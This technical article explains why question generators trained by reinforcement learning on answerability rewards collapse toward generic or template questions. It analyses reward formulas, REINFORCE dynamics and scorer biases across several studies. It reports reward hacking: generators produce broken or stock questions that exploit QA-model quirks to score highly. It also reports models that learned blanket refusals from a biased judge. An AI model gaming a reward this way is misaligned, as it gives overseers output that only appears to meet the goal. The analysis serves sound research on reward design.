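# Why question generators trained by reinforcement learning for answerability drift toward generic questions

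## Question generators and the drift toward generic questions

A question generator is a language model that takes a passage of text and outputs a question about it. Since 2017 researchers have often trained such models in two stages. First the model learns to imitate questions that people wrote. Then it generates its own questions, a scoring program rates them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Answerability is an obvious thing to score. A second model, called the question-answering (QA) model, tries to answer each question from the passage, and the question scores higher when the answer is correct or has high confidence. But a question can be easy to answer and still have little to do with the specific passage, so generators trained on this score can drift toward a few safe phrasings that fit almost any text.

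### What the questions are for

In *Learning to Ask*, Du, Shao and Cardie (2017) built one of the first neural networks that turned sentences into reading-comprehension questions without hand-written grammar rules. They wanted to generate classroom exercises, questions for chatbots to ask, and training data for question-answering (QA) models. QA models learn from large sets of questions with answers, which people are slow to write. For SQuAD, the Stanford dataset behind most of the early generators, crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. A working generator can add to such a set very cheaply.

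Large language models now do the same jobs. In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025), a model writes questions for testing systems that look up documents before they answer. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that asks the user a clarifying question when a request leaves something out. Clarifying questions are unusual because their answers are supposed to be missing from the text. They provide some of the best evidence on generic questions, but that evidence applies only partly to comprehension questions.

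Answer-aware question generators receive a passage and an answer, and write a question that leads to that answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) built one in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*. Answer-agnostic generators receive only the passage and select what to ask about. Examples include the model of Du and colleagues and the later one of Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*. According to *A Novel Approach to Scalable and Automatic Topic-Controlled Question Generation in Education* (2025), educators tend to value answer-agnostic generators more because they allow more open-ended questions, but they are also harder to build.

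Whether the answer is fixed affects the drift, because the scorer can check the QA model's answer against a fixed one. If no answer is fixed, the scorer can only check whether the QA model answered with high confidence, so the generator can ask about the easiest fact in the passage every time.

### Learning from one human question

The first training stage is supervised: the model sees a passage and a question that a person wrote about it, and training raises the probability of that question. The model builds a question word by word, so the probability of the whole is a product:

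P(question | passage) = P(word 1 | passage) × P(word 2 | passage, word 1) × P(word 3 | passage, words 1–2) × …

During training, the model predicts each word from the human writer's previous words, a method called teacher forcing. When it later writes alone, it predicts from its own previous words, and one strange word leaves it continuing a text unlike those it was trained on. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors accumulate as the model writes.

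Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias hurts models in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites work on both sides, then measures error accumulation directly and finds that teacher-forced models do suffer from it.

Question generation has a second gap, which would remain even if the first one closed. A passage supports many good questions, but the training data usually contains only one. Du and colleagues counted 1.4 human questions per sentence in their version of SQuAD. Hosking and Riedel (2019) worked with an answer-aware generator in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* and had exactly one question for each pair of passage and answer. The supervised loss gives no credit for a valid question that the human writer did not choose, so the model gets little guidance on how to spread probability over the alternatives. Xie and colleagues also call this gap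 exposure bias, which slightly blurs the distinction between the two. This gap is the usual argument for a second training stage, which scores the model's own questions without needing a human question for comparison.

### Policy, reward and beam search

A short passage, adapted from one that Yuan and colleagues used, makes the second stage easier to follow:

> In 1066 Duke William II of Normandy conquered England. King Harold II died at the Battle of Hastings.

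Three candidate questions all have the answer 1066. The system built by Yuan and colleagues produced the first two, and the third is invented for comparison.

- when did the battle of hastings take place?
- in what year was the battle of hastings fought?
- what year did this happen?

The *policy* is the generator's probability distribution over questions for a given passage. It might put 10% on the first candidate, 6% on the second, 4% on the third, and spread the rest over a vast number of other word sequences. The percentages should change when the passage does.

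The *reward* is a single number for a finished question. For an answerability reward, the QA model answers each candidate question from the passage. All three candidates here could earn full marks. The passage contains only one year, so leaving the battle out of "what year did this happen?" doesn't lower the score. The score also doesn't depend on whether the question would suit a passage about something else, such as a volcano.

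The policy then generates a complete question and receives a reward, and the update makes that question more probable if it scored above a baseline and less probable if it scored below. Starting from random words would be hopeless, because nearly all possible sequences are gibberish. Ranzato and colleagues put the typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and the typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which gives at least 10⁴⁰ sequences. They therefore began with the supervised model and shifted gradually to the reward. Yuan and colleagues adapted this method to question generation and used the QA model's accuracy as one of their rewards. They also continued some supervised training during the second stage so that the new updates would not erase what the model had already learned.

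*Beam search* is a way of generating questions from the policy. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable word at each step, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial questions at each step. Suppose the first word is "what" with probability 0.40, "when" with 0.35 and "in" with 0.25. With k = 2, the search keeps "what" and "when" and drops every question that begins with "in". It then extends both. If "did" follows "when" with probability 0.9, then "when did" has probability 0.315. If "year" is the most probable word after "what", at 0.5, then "what year" has probability 0.20, so "when did" now ranks first. The search continues until the questions are complete and returns the most probable of them.

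Du and colleagues used beam search with a beam width of three to generate questions from their trained model. Yuan and colleagues also used beam search during training, because they could not get the reward to rise with randomly sampled questions.

### Three failures that look alike

People who complain that a generator has become repetitive, or has "gamed" its reward, may mean any of three things.

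One failure is generic collapse, where the policy writes similar questions for different passages. *Ask to Learn* (Scialom and Staiano, 2019) trained a small generator and rewarded it for questions answerable from the surrounding paragraph but not from the source sentence. The generator produced "what was the name of the album?" both for a passage about the Seekers, a band that took a job on a cruise ship, and for a passage about the record producer Phil Spector.

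A generic question, in this sense, is one that could be asked about many passages with little or no change. *Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords* (2021) measures the opposite quality, specificity, by how few contexts a question fits. A question can be broad without being generic. In *Generating Question-Answer Hierarchies* (2019), crowdworkers compared deliberately general questions with narrow ones about the same paragraph, and in 89.5% of cases they thought the answer to the general question would tell them more about it. "How did the Normans come to rule England?" is broad, but nobody could ask it about the Phil Spector passage.

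Candidate narrowing occurs when the questions generated for a single passage become near-copies of each other. The two real Hastings questions are a mild case: "when did the battle of hastings take place?" and "in what year was the battle of hastings fought?" Anyone who can answer one can answer the other. Some of this repetition is unavoidable once the answer is fixed at 1066, but it is more wasteful when the generator could have asked about Harold or the Normans instead. Beam search makes near-copies more likely in every kind of text generation, and *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) notes that the candidates in a beam often differ only in punctuation or minor changes in word form.

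The last failure is unreadable text that still scores well. Hosking and Riedel gave their generator a passage on the founders of Methodism with "john wesley and charles wesley" as the answer. After training on the QA reward, it produced "who in anglicans ?" In the passage, the word "anglicans" stands in brackets right after the two names, which is enough for the QA model to find the answer. Human raters also marked down a second version, trained on both the QA reward and a fluency reward, with fluency falling from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75 on a five-point scale.

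These failures can occur separately. The question "who in anglicans ?" is badly formed but not generic, since it would make no sense with another passage. A policy could generate five near-copies of one question for each passage, with each set specific to its passage. It could also ask the same five varied stock questions about every passage, and checking one passage at a time would not reveal the repetition. A test or remedy for one failure may therefore miss the other two.

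### Who pays for generic questions

For a tutor the cost is plain enough. A pupil can answer "what year did this happen?" by scanning the page for digits.

The evidence on synthetic training data is more mixed. Sultan, Chandel and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Diversity in Question Generation for QA*, found that QA models learn more from the varied questions produced by random sampling than from those produced by beam search. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) reports that beam search produced highly repetitive question-answer pairs and describes diversity as crucial for the models trained on them. But *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) compared several decoding methods and found minimal differences in final QA performance. Sampling did slightly better, but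 the researchers kept beam search because it was about twice as efficient.

Variety alone is not enough, either. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), synthetic data was about as diverse as human data, and it trained worse models even where it was clearly more diverse. Moderate differences in variety seem to matter somewhat, depending on the setup. But the decoding experiments compare ways of drawing questions from a generator, so they probably understate the damage from a generator that produces the same question for every passage.

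The DataMorgana researchers assume that a modern model's individual questions are typically excellent, and they checked about 200 by hand to confirm this. They still consider diversity an open problem, because models produce the obvious types of question and few others. A system can therefore do well on a test set built from these questions and fail on the ones its users ask.

Dialogue systems can also rely on a safe phrasing. *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused* (2020) points out that a system rewarded for new information can almost always earn that reward by asking "What else?" *CLAIM* guards against repetition by giving the model its earlier questions, each labeled with the kind of information it asks for, so that the next question has to cover something new.

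### Generic before any reinforcement learning

Supervised models also produce generic questions, so the second training stage is not the only cause. Rao and Daumé III (2019), in *Answer-based Adversarial Training for Generating Clarification Questions*, trained a generator on questions that shoppers had asked about home and kitchen products on Amazon. With supervised training alone, it produced "highly generic" questions such as "What are the dimensions?" Only 11% of the three-word sequences in its output were unique, against 69% in the human questions, though the human questions were also longer, which helps raise that percentage. Scialom and Staiano's supervised model already scored near the maximum on their repetition measure on one of their two datasets, before any reward was used.

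Much larger models still show this tendency. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) reports that they tend to write vague questions from a given context. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), most models wrote questions as diverse as human ones, but some of the most capable, including GPT-4.1, wrote less diverse questions that still did well on clarity and correctness.

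A repetitive generator proves little about reinforcement learning unless it is compared with the same generator before that training. Xie and colleagues made this comparison. Their supervised model asked a "what year" question 11.2% of the time, and that share rose to 45.0% after reinforcement learning on answerability alone. Reinforcement learning clearly caused the increase. Most of the "what year" questions still name something from the passage, so the model drifted toward one template but did not yet ask the same question of every passage. The generator was a recurrent network, tiny by current standards.

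Rao and Daumé III ran a similar comparison with a different reward and got the opposite result. They scored each question by how useful its answer would be to someone reading the product description. Human raters judged specificity on a scale where 4 meant a question suited pretty much only that product. Average specificity rose from 3.05 to 3.29, and to 3.52 when the scorer also trained against the generator. The scorer had learned to distinguish a product's own questions from questions picked at random from other products, which may be why generic questions had no special advantage.

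## How an answerability reward is computed and what it overpays

An answerability reward depends only on how a QA model responds to one question about one passage. Unlike the scorer that Rao and Daumé III used, it involves no comparison with other texts. Researchers have scored the model's response in three main ways: by comparing its answer with a target answer, by measuring its confidence in its preferred answer, or by measuring the probability it gives to the target. Each method gives the maximum reward to some questions that a careful reader would rate lower, and the methods differ in which questions they overrate.

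### Word overlap with the target answer

Yuan and colleagues gave each generated question and its passage to a QA model, which selected a stretch of the passage as its answer. They scored the overlap between that stretch and the target answer with F1, a standard measure that combines two fractions:

> precision = shared words ÷ words in the QA model's answer
>
> recall = shared words ÷ words in the target answer
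>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the target is "john wesley and charles wesley" and the QA model returns only "john wesley". Precision is 1, recall is 2/5, and F1 is 0.57.

To score well, a question must lead this particular QA model to the right words. It doesn't have to be grammatical or give a person enough information to find the answer. The QA model's confidence doesn't affect the reward either, so a question scores the same whether the right answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives or nearly certain.

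Yuan and colleagues warned that the reward could produce "friendly" questions, which would be too simple or would exploit quirks of the QA model. They stopped the generator from copying the answer's words into the question, which was the most obvious way to inflate the reward. Training on the reward then raised the QA score from 65.3 to 74.2 out of 100, above the 70.5 that human-written questions scored with the same QA model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 175.7 to 300.9, a sign that the wording had become less natural.

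Many of the new questions had the question word at the end, as in "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" This order resembles the sentence that contains the answer, which makes the two easier to match. It also works against generic questions, because it relies on wording from the passage. But "in complexity theory, it is known as what?" also got the maximum score, and that question could be asked about almost any concept in a complexity theory textbook.

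### Confidence in any answer

Xie and colleagues worked without target answers, so they rewarded the QA model's confidence instead. Their QA model, SpanBERT, gives every word in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. The reward depends on the best pair, up to a maximum answer length:

> confidence = highest value of √(P(start) × P(end)) over all allowed answers
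>
> reward = −log(1 − confidence + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. A confidence of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, a confidence of 0.9 gives 2.30, and a confidence of 0.99 gives 4.61. Xie and colleagues then subtracted a baseline of log 2, or 0.69, so training makes a question more probable when SpanBERT's confidence is above one half and less probable when it is below. The lowest possible net reward is about −0.69, while a confidence of 0.99 gives a net reward of 3.91. They chose this scaling because the generator mostly produced questions below the baseline and they wanted the better ones to count for more. As a side effect, the largest updates come from questions on which SpanBERT is almost certain.

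A question therefore scores well if one answer stands out. That answer can be wrong, since the formula doesn't include a correct one. The question can also have no answer in the passage, because the probabilities cover only the passage's words and the formula has no option for "no answer". "What year did this happen?" scores very well on any passage with a single date.

### Probability of the target answer

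The remaining method combines a target answer with a measure of confidence. Gou, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Question Generation with Retrieval-Augmented Style Transfer*, used a QA model that writes its answer word by word. They measured how probable it found each word of the target answer, given the passage, the question and the earlier words of that answer:

> reward = exp( (1/T) × Σ log P(answer word i | passage, question, earlier answer words) )

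The reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's T words. Dividing the summed log probabilities by T keeps long answers from getting lower rewards just because they have more words. If each word of a five-word answer has probability 0.9, the reward is 0.9, whereas the plain product would be 0.59.

However, the division can give too high a reward to poor questions with multi-word answers. Once the QA model has the words "john wesley and charles", it can supply the final "wesley" whatever the question was. Suppose a poor question gives the first word of that answer a probability of only 0.1, and the other four words have a probability of 0.95 each. The reward is still 0.61. A question with the one-word answer "1066" would get only 0.1 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.1.

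*RLPR* (2025) addresses a similar problem in training models to reason. It rewards a model's reasoning according to how probable it makes a known answer. Because this probability also depends on the problem and on the answer itself, *RLPR* subtracts the probability that the answer has without any reasoning. For a question generator, the equivalent would be to subtract the answer's probability when the QA model sees the passage but no question. Scialom and Staiano's reward similarly subtracts the question's answerability given the source sentence.

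Zhu and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the answerability reward for QA models that select a span of the passage. Their formula is exp(−loss), which equals the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer's first word as the start of the span, times the probability it assigns to the answer's last word as the end. This is the strictest of the rewards described here because a question must lead the model to the chosen answer with confidence.

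Two of their examples show how much the target answer helps. On a passage about pharmacists' reviews, "what is the dose of the drug ?" could apply to thousands of medical texts, but it scored only 0.11 out of 100 because it didn't lead to the target. On a passage about building contracts, a human had written "In the most common construction procurement, who acts as the project coordinator?" and the generator produced "Who is the project coordinator?" The shorter question scored 100, and 99.98 on two classifiers of relevance to the passage. A generic question can pass even the strict test if the passage contains only one thing of the kind it asks for.

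### The "what year" experiment

Xie and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Most require combining facts from different parts of the text. They trained a small recurrent generator on these questions, then trained copies of it with different rewards. They computed the answerability reward with SpanBERT, which they had also trained on HotpotQA and which gave exactly the right answer to 70.6% of the held-out questions. Six crowdworkers then rated questions about 200 random test documents without knowing which model had written each one. Each question received three ratings.

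Training on answerability alone raised the average reward by 0.21, so the optimization worked. It also raised BLEU-4, a measure of word-sequence overlap with the human-written question, from 13.46 to 13.95. But the share of questions that people judged answerable fell from 0.67 to 0.46. Fluency fell from 3.98 to 3.82 on a five-point scale, and relevance fell from 2.77 to 2.63 on a three-point scale.

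The fall came from readable questions that could not be answered from the document. The raters left out unreadable questions when they judged answerability, and the share of unreadable questions hardly changed (11.8% before, 11.0% after).

This same model's "what year" questions had gone from 11.2% to 45.0% of its output. Xie and colleagues blame SpanBERT's training data. Many HotpotQA questions ask for a date, so SpanBERT may have learned that "what year" questions tend to have answers. That would be a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that helps on the training data without being the reason an answer is right.

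Their examples fit that explanation. One high-scoring question was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" The passage is about a book published in 1922, which presumably gave SpanBERT a year to select. A low-scoring one was "8 Spruce Street and the original World Trade Center, are located in which country?" That question makes sense, and the passage names the United States. But answering it required comparing two buildings and knowing that the United States is a country, and Xie and colleagues think SpanBERT was not good enough at such reasoning. Overall, the median reward was low both for questions that people could answer and for questions that they could not.

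The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate it from other possible causes. A direct test would retrain SpanBERT on data with fewer date questions and run the reinforcement learning again. Some of the shift might remain, because a year stands out in most passages and the confidence formula doesn't measure whether that year is the correct answer.

Xie and colleagues also trained a copy of the generator on a relevance reward, which came from a classifier that judges whether a question belongs with its document. Human-rated answerability rose to 0.70, higher than with the answerability reward. Training on fluency, relevance and answerability together gave 0.53, so adding the other two rewards recovered only a third of the drop in answerability.

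### High scores for broken questions

Hosking and Riedel tested a reward that does check the answer. They rebuilt the generator of Yuan and colleagues using SQuAD data and kept the F1 reward, but used a newer QA model, QANet, as the scorer.

Training with the QA reward alone raised the QA score by 3.9 points but worsened perplexity by 226. This model wrote "who in anglicans ?" Because its question had to target a given answer, it could not ask for the easiest fact in the passage, so it learned to point to the words beside the answer.

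The obvious fix is to reward fluency as well. With both rewards, the QA score still rose by 2.0 points and perplexity improved by 16.3, but human raters scored the questions lower on both fluency and relevance. Three workers rated 300 generated questions for this comparison. They did not rate the model trained on the QA reward alone, so their ratings apply only to the two rewards together.

Across the rated questions, the QA score had a correlation of 0.439 with human relevance ratings, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those ratings. The fluency score had a lower correlation, 0.355. According to Hosking and Riedel, the scores identified the worst questions well but distinguished poorly among the better ones. They suggest using the scores to filter or rank finished questions, where the generator cannot learn the scores' weaknesses.

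### Why one comparison favored answerability

Zhu and Hauff reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They said earlier researchers had tested each reward with different data, models and settings, so they tested nine rewards on one generator. Eight of the rewards came from versions of BERT, a language model that processes text but does not generate it, and the ninth was based on word overlap with the human-written question. Three computer science students rated the resulting questions for 100 passages. The reward based on the probability of the target answer scored highest on relevance and answerability.

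The table shows the share of questions that human raters considered answerable in the two experiments.

| Reward used in training | Xie and colleagues, HotpotQA | Zhu and Hauff, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confidence in any answer | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the target answer | – | 0.72 |
| Relevance to the passage | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Fluency | 0.61 | 0.63 |

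Both groups relied on human yes-or-no judgments, and both saw automatic scores rise for rewards that people did not like, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the reward formula. Zhu and Hauff's best-performing reward checks the target answer, and Xie and colleagues never tested a reward that does. When Zhu and Hauff tried the confidence formula, answerability fell from 0.67 to 0.66 and relevance fell from 2.32 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. Neither experiment therefore supports rewarding confidence alone, and the finding that answerability rewards work best in Zhu and Hauff's comparison applies only to those that check the target answer.

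That still leaves a gap between a loss of 0.01 and a loss of 0.21 for nearly the same formula. The data and the scorer probably both contribute. SQuAD questions need less reasoning than HotpotQA questions, and the BERT scorer gave exactly the right answer to 80.3% of held-out SQuAD questions, against SpanBERT's 70.6% on HotpotQA. The generators also differed. Zhu and Hauff gave theirs the answer to ask about, and weighted the supervised loss four times as heavily as the reinforcement learning loss. Under those conditions, a generator that has learned to write "who" questions for people's names will not easily switch to "what year". Because the data, scorer and generator all differed at once, we can't tell how much each one matters.

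The gain is also uncertain, because on 100 passages a rise from 0.67 to 0.72 amounts to about five more answerable questions. Zhu and Hauff write that training on a reward always improved the corresponding score, but in their results the target-answer score fell slightly, from 65.60 to 65.48. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' QA score rose by almost nine points. Training may not have optimized the generator strongly enough against the BERT scorer to expose the scorer's weaknesses, and the reward may not explain all of the improvement in ratings.

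The conflict with Hosking and Riedel is harder to settle, since both groups used SQuAD and a target answer. The fluency reward may explain it. Hosking and Riedel's raters only saw questions from models trained with the QA reward and the fluency reward together, and in Zhu and Hauff's experiment a fluency reward alone lowered both answerability and relevance. The older scorer could also explain the conflict.

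The target answer cannot explain why the relevance reward did well in one experiment and badly in the other. Xie and colleagues credit its success to fewer "ghost entities", names that appear in the question but not in the document. Zhu and Hauff's supervised model already scored 85 out of 100 on a similar classifier, so the reward may have had fewer such errors to remove.

Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward correlates with human judgment before training on it, but this check would have picked the wrong reward in Zhu and Hauff's data. Confidence in any answer had the highest correlation with human answerability, at only 0.11, and training on it didn't help. The target-answer reward had a correlation of 0.03 and gave the best results. The correlations were measured on questions the models had already written, and reinforcement learning leads a model to write new ones.

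### What a stronger scorer changes

Even a perfect QA model would give "what year did this happen?" the top score on the Hastings passage. A better scorer can't fix this, because the problem is in what the reward measures. It could fix scoring mistakes, such as high confidence when asked what year a book was born. Xie and colleagues expected answerability rewards to become more useful as QA models improved. The most direct test of this would be to repeat their experiment with a modern scorer and count the "what year" questions. Recent work offers less direct evidence.

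*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared language models' verdicts on 200 answers with human verdicts and concluded that the models can judge answers reliably. If such a judge replaced F1, a QA model would no longer lose points for wording a correct answer differently from the reference. But a bad question that happens to lead to the right answer would still score well.

Judging the question itself has proved harder. In *QGEval* (2024), GPT-4 was the best automatic judge of answerability on 450 generated questions, but its correlation with human ratings was below 0.4. *ErrEval* (2026) has language models diagnose a question's errors before they score it. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage cannot answer, this raised LLaMA-3's accuracy at classifying questions as answerable or unanswerable from 62.9% to 67.5%, so a reward based on its judgments would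 still be wrong for about a third of questions.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize generic questions. Experts read research papers and labeled whether questions about them were grounded in the paper. A question failed if it could apply to almost any paper, such as "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?" GPT-5 matched the experts' labels 49% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 30% of the time. Because the labels were yes or no, always choosing the more common one would have matched at least half the time. A 20-billion-parameter model with extra layers trained on the experts' ratings reached 70%. Newer general models may do better, but in this test a judge needed training on human ratings to recognize generic questions.

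QA models also tend to answer everything, which makes unanswerable questions look answerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that were at the frontier in mid-2025 on questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and reasoning training made models worse at it by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem has no solution, but their answers often don't indicate this. A reward based on those signals might therefore be more accurate than one based on the answers.

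A failed answer is also ambiguous, because the question may be either hard or badly written. *Ask-E* (2026) trains a question writer by rewarding questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for a panel of small models. The researchers found that it helped to reward too-easy questions more than too-hard ones, and they suspect that unclear questions tend to end up in the too-hard group. Stronger models would fail fewer good questions, but their failures would still be ambiguous in this way.

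Better scorers also make new kinds of mistakes. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (Thorne, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) trained a Llama-2 generator to write harder questions, using a reward derived from the mistakes of three QA models that roughly matched human performance on SQuAD. Human annotators found valid question-answer pairs for 52% of 50 passages before reinforcement learning and 52% to 56% after it, so the harder questions were no less answerable.

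The judges that checked the output, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, consistently passed questions as answerable when the generator had invented a plausible detail. Given a passage about an unnamed museum, for example, the generator asked "What year did the Tate acquire the statue of St John the Baptist?", though the passage never mentioned the Tate. SpanBERT had instead overrated questions that fit the template it scored highest. Using the judges' approval as the reward would make questions sound more specific without tying them more closely to the passage.

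Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, provide the most detailed evidence on how a scorer's bias reaches the model it trains, though on a different task. In 814 training runs, they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", usually with another language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes on single answers hardly spread to new questions, but its tendency to reject answers to a whole kind of question did. At a strict threshold, one judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training.

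The trained models were also more extreme than their judges. At that threshold, the judges still accepted 13% to 45% of the correct answers about former states, while the Llama models trained on their verdicts refused 89% to 98% of those questions. If question generators behave the same way, a mild SpanBERT preference for "what year" questions, applied to the whole category, could have been enough to produce 45% of them.

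Models trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, learned to abstain and still answered all the questions about these capitals. A majority vote of five smaller judges did not help, because they shared the same uncertainty, and models trained on the vote refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. Yue and Vance also found that the effects of rewarding an answer's form easily carry over to new questions. When the grader favored long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A phrase like "what year" is also a matter of form, and a generator can use it on any passage with a date. Language-model judges of open-ended work seem to have the same problem. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), training on such a judge's scores soon produced high rewards but worse answers.

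## How the training update concentrates probability on a few questions

In the models that Yue and Vance trained, mild biases in the judges became near-certain refusals. Training on an average reward can exaggerate biases in this way because the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring question, however small its lead, instead of dividing it in proportion to the scores. Real training stops before that point, and which questions remain when it stops depends partly on luck and partly on what the supervised model already preferred.

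### The REINFORCE update

Yuan and colleagues trained their generator with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that newer methods for language models still build on. For one passage, write π(y) for the policy's probability of question y, and r(y) for that question's reward. The average reward is

> J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum covers every possible question. The QA model stays fixed during training, so the rewards don't change and only the probabilities can move. If ∇ stands for the direction in which a change to the generator's parameters raises a quantity fastest, then

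> ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

No computer can add up 10⁴⁰ questions. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over questions that the policy itself generates:

> ∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Training can estimate that average from a few questions. It generates a question, scores it, and adjusts the parameters to make that question more probable, in proportion to the reward.

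An F1 reward is never negative, so this rule would never directly push a bad question down. The baseline b solves this by replacing r(y) with r(y) − b. For a constant b, this leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

> Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes individual updates less noisy. Yuan and colleagues used the running average of recent rewards as the baseline and divided the difference by the running standard deviation. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

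To see how questions compete, suppose that each question has its own adjustable number z, and that its probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all questions. The average update is then

> push on z(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − J)

The term in brackets is the question's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. The advantage is multiplied by the question's probability because the policy generates common questions more often, so they get more updates. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the loss of variety to this multiplier.

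Here is an invented policy with four questions for one passage. The average reward is 0.60.

| Question | Probability | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.015 |
| Specific A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Specific B | 0.25 | 0.7 | +0.025 |
| Specific C | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.040 |

The generic question has the highest reward, but specific question B starts out more common and gets the larger initial push. As B becomes more probable, the average reward climbs toward 0.7 and B's advantage shrinks toward zero, while the generic question still scores 0.2 above the average. With enough exact updates, the generic question wins. Sinha and colleagues write that the question with the largest initial push always wins, but this claim is too strong when rewards differ. In a short training run, however, B could easily still be ahead at the end.

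### When several questions tie

J is an average score, so it can't exceed the highest score of any single question, and a policy maximizes it by putting all its probability on a top-scoring question. If one question scores 0.90 and the next best scores 0.89, the policy maximizes J only by asking the first question every time.

Answerability rewards also give many questions the same score, as with the three Hastings questions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes the extreme case where every output scores either 0 or 1. A policy that always gives the same passing output and a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand passing outputs both have an average reward of 1, so they are equally good under the plain REINFORCE objective.

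In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that without a bonus for randomness, a policy that puts all its probability on one output is among the best. They state that every optimal policy does this, but when several outputs tie for best, any mixture of them does equally well. Their experiment suggests that training tends to end near a concentrated policy anyway. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

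Under the push formula, probability can concentrate on a few questions even when others earn the same reward. Suppose two questions earn 1 and start at 30% and 20%, while a third earns 0 and starts at 50%. The first two have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a push 1.5 times as large. When exact updates have reduced the third question to 1%, the first two are at about 82% and 17%, so their ratio has grown from 3:2 to almost 5:1.

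Sinha and colleagues observed a similar result on a small grid where an agent earned the same high reward in four separate regions. Training with GRPO put most of the agent's probability on one region, even with an added bonus for randomness. A grid is much simpler than a language model, but the correct answer is known exactly, so the collapse is easy to see.

### How chance settles a tie

If two questions earn the same reward and start out equally common, the average update favors neither. But each actual update is computed from the particular questions the policy happened to generate, so it can favor one over the other.

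Suppose a policy generates two questions with 50% probability each, both earn a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. Each update makes the policy more likely to generate the question it has just generated. These changes cancel out across many separate training runs, but within any single run the policy drifts away from an even split.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that, in a simplified model, a policy that already gives only correct outputs still spreads its probability less evenly, on average, after each update without a KL penalty. They also trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. After it reached 100% accuracy on its training routes, its accuracy stayed there, but the number of different correct routes it produced kept falling until it gave only one for each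 pair of start and end points.

A baseline would stop this particular drift. If every output earns a reward of 1 and the baseline is also 1, r − b is zero and the policy doesn't change. But earlier in training, some outputs still fail, which keeps the baseline below 1. Only the good questions that the policy happens to generate then get positive updates.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that training can concentrate probability even when the reward contains no information. They called this the peakiness effect. In a simulation, they took the next-word probabilities of a real translation model, gave every word a reward of 1, and applied one REINFORCE update. The ten most probable words almost always gained probability. Average entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability,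 fell from 2.9 to 2.85. With a reward that favored some words, it fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, so the model chose the same word practically every time.

The researchers then trained a full German–English translation model. A reward based on BLEU raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. Almost all of the gain could therefore have come from making probable words more probable. When the researchers subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, the model stopped improving, which also suggests an effect that doesn't depend on the reward.

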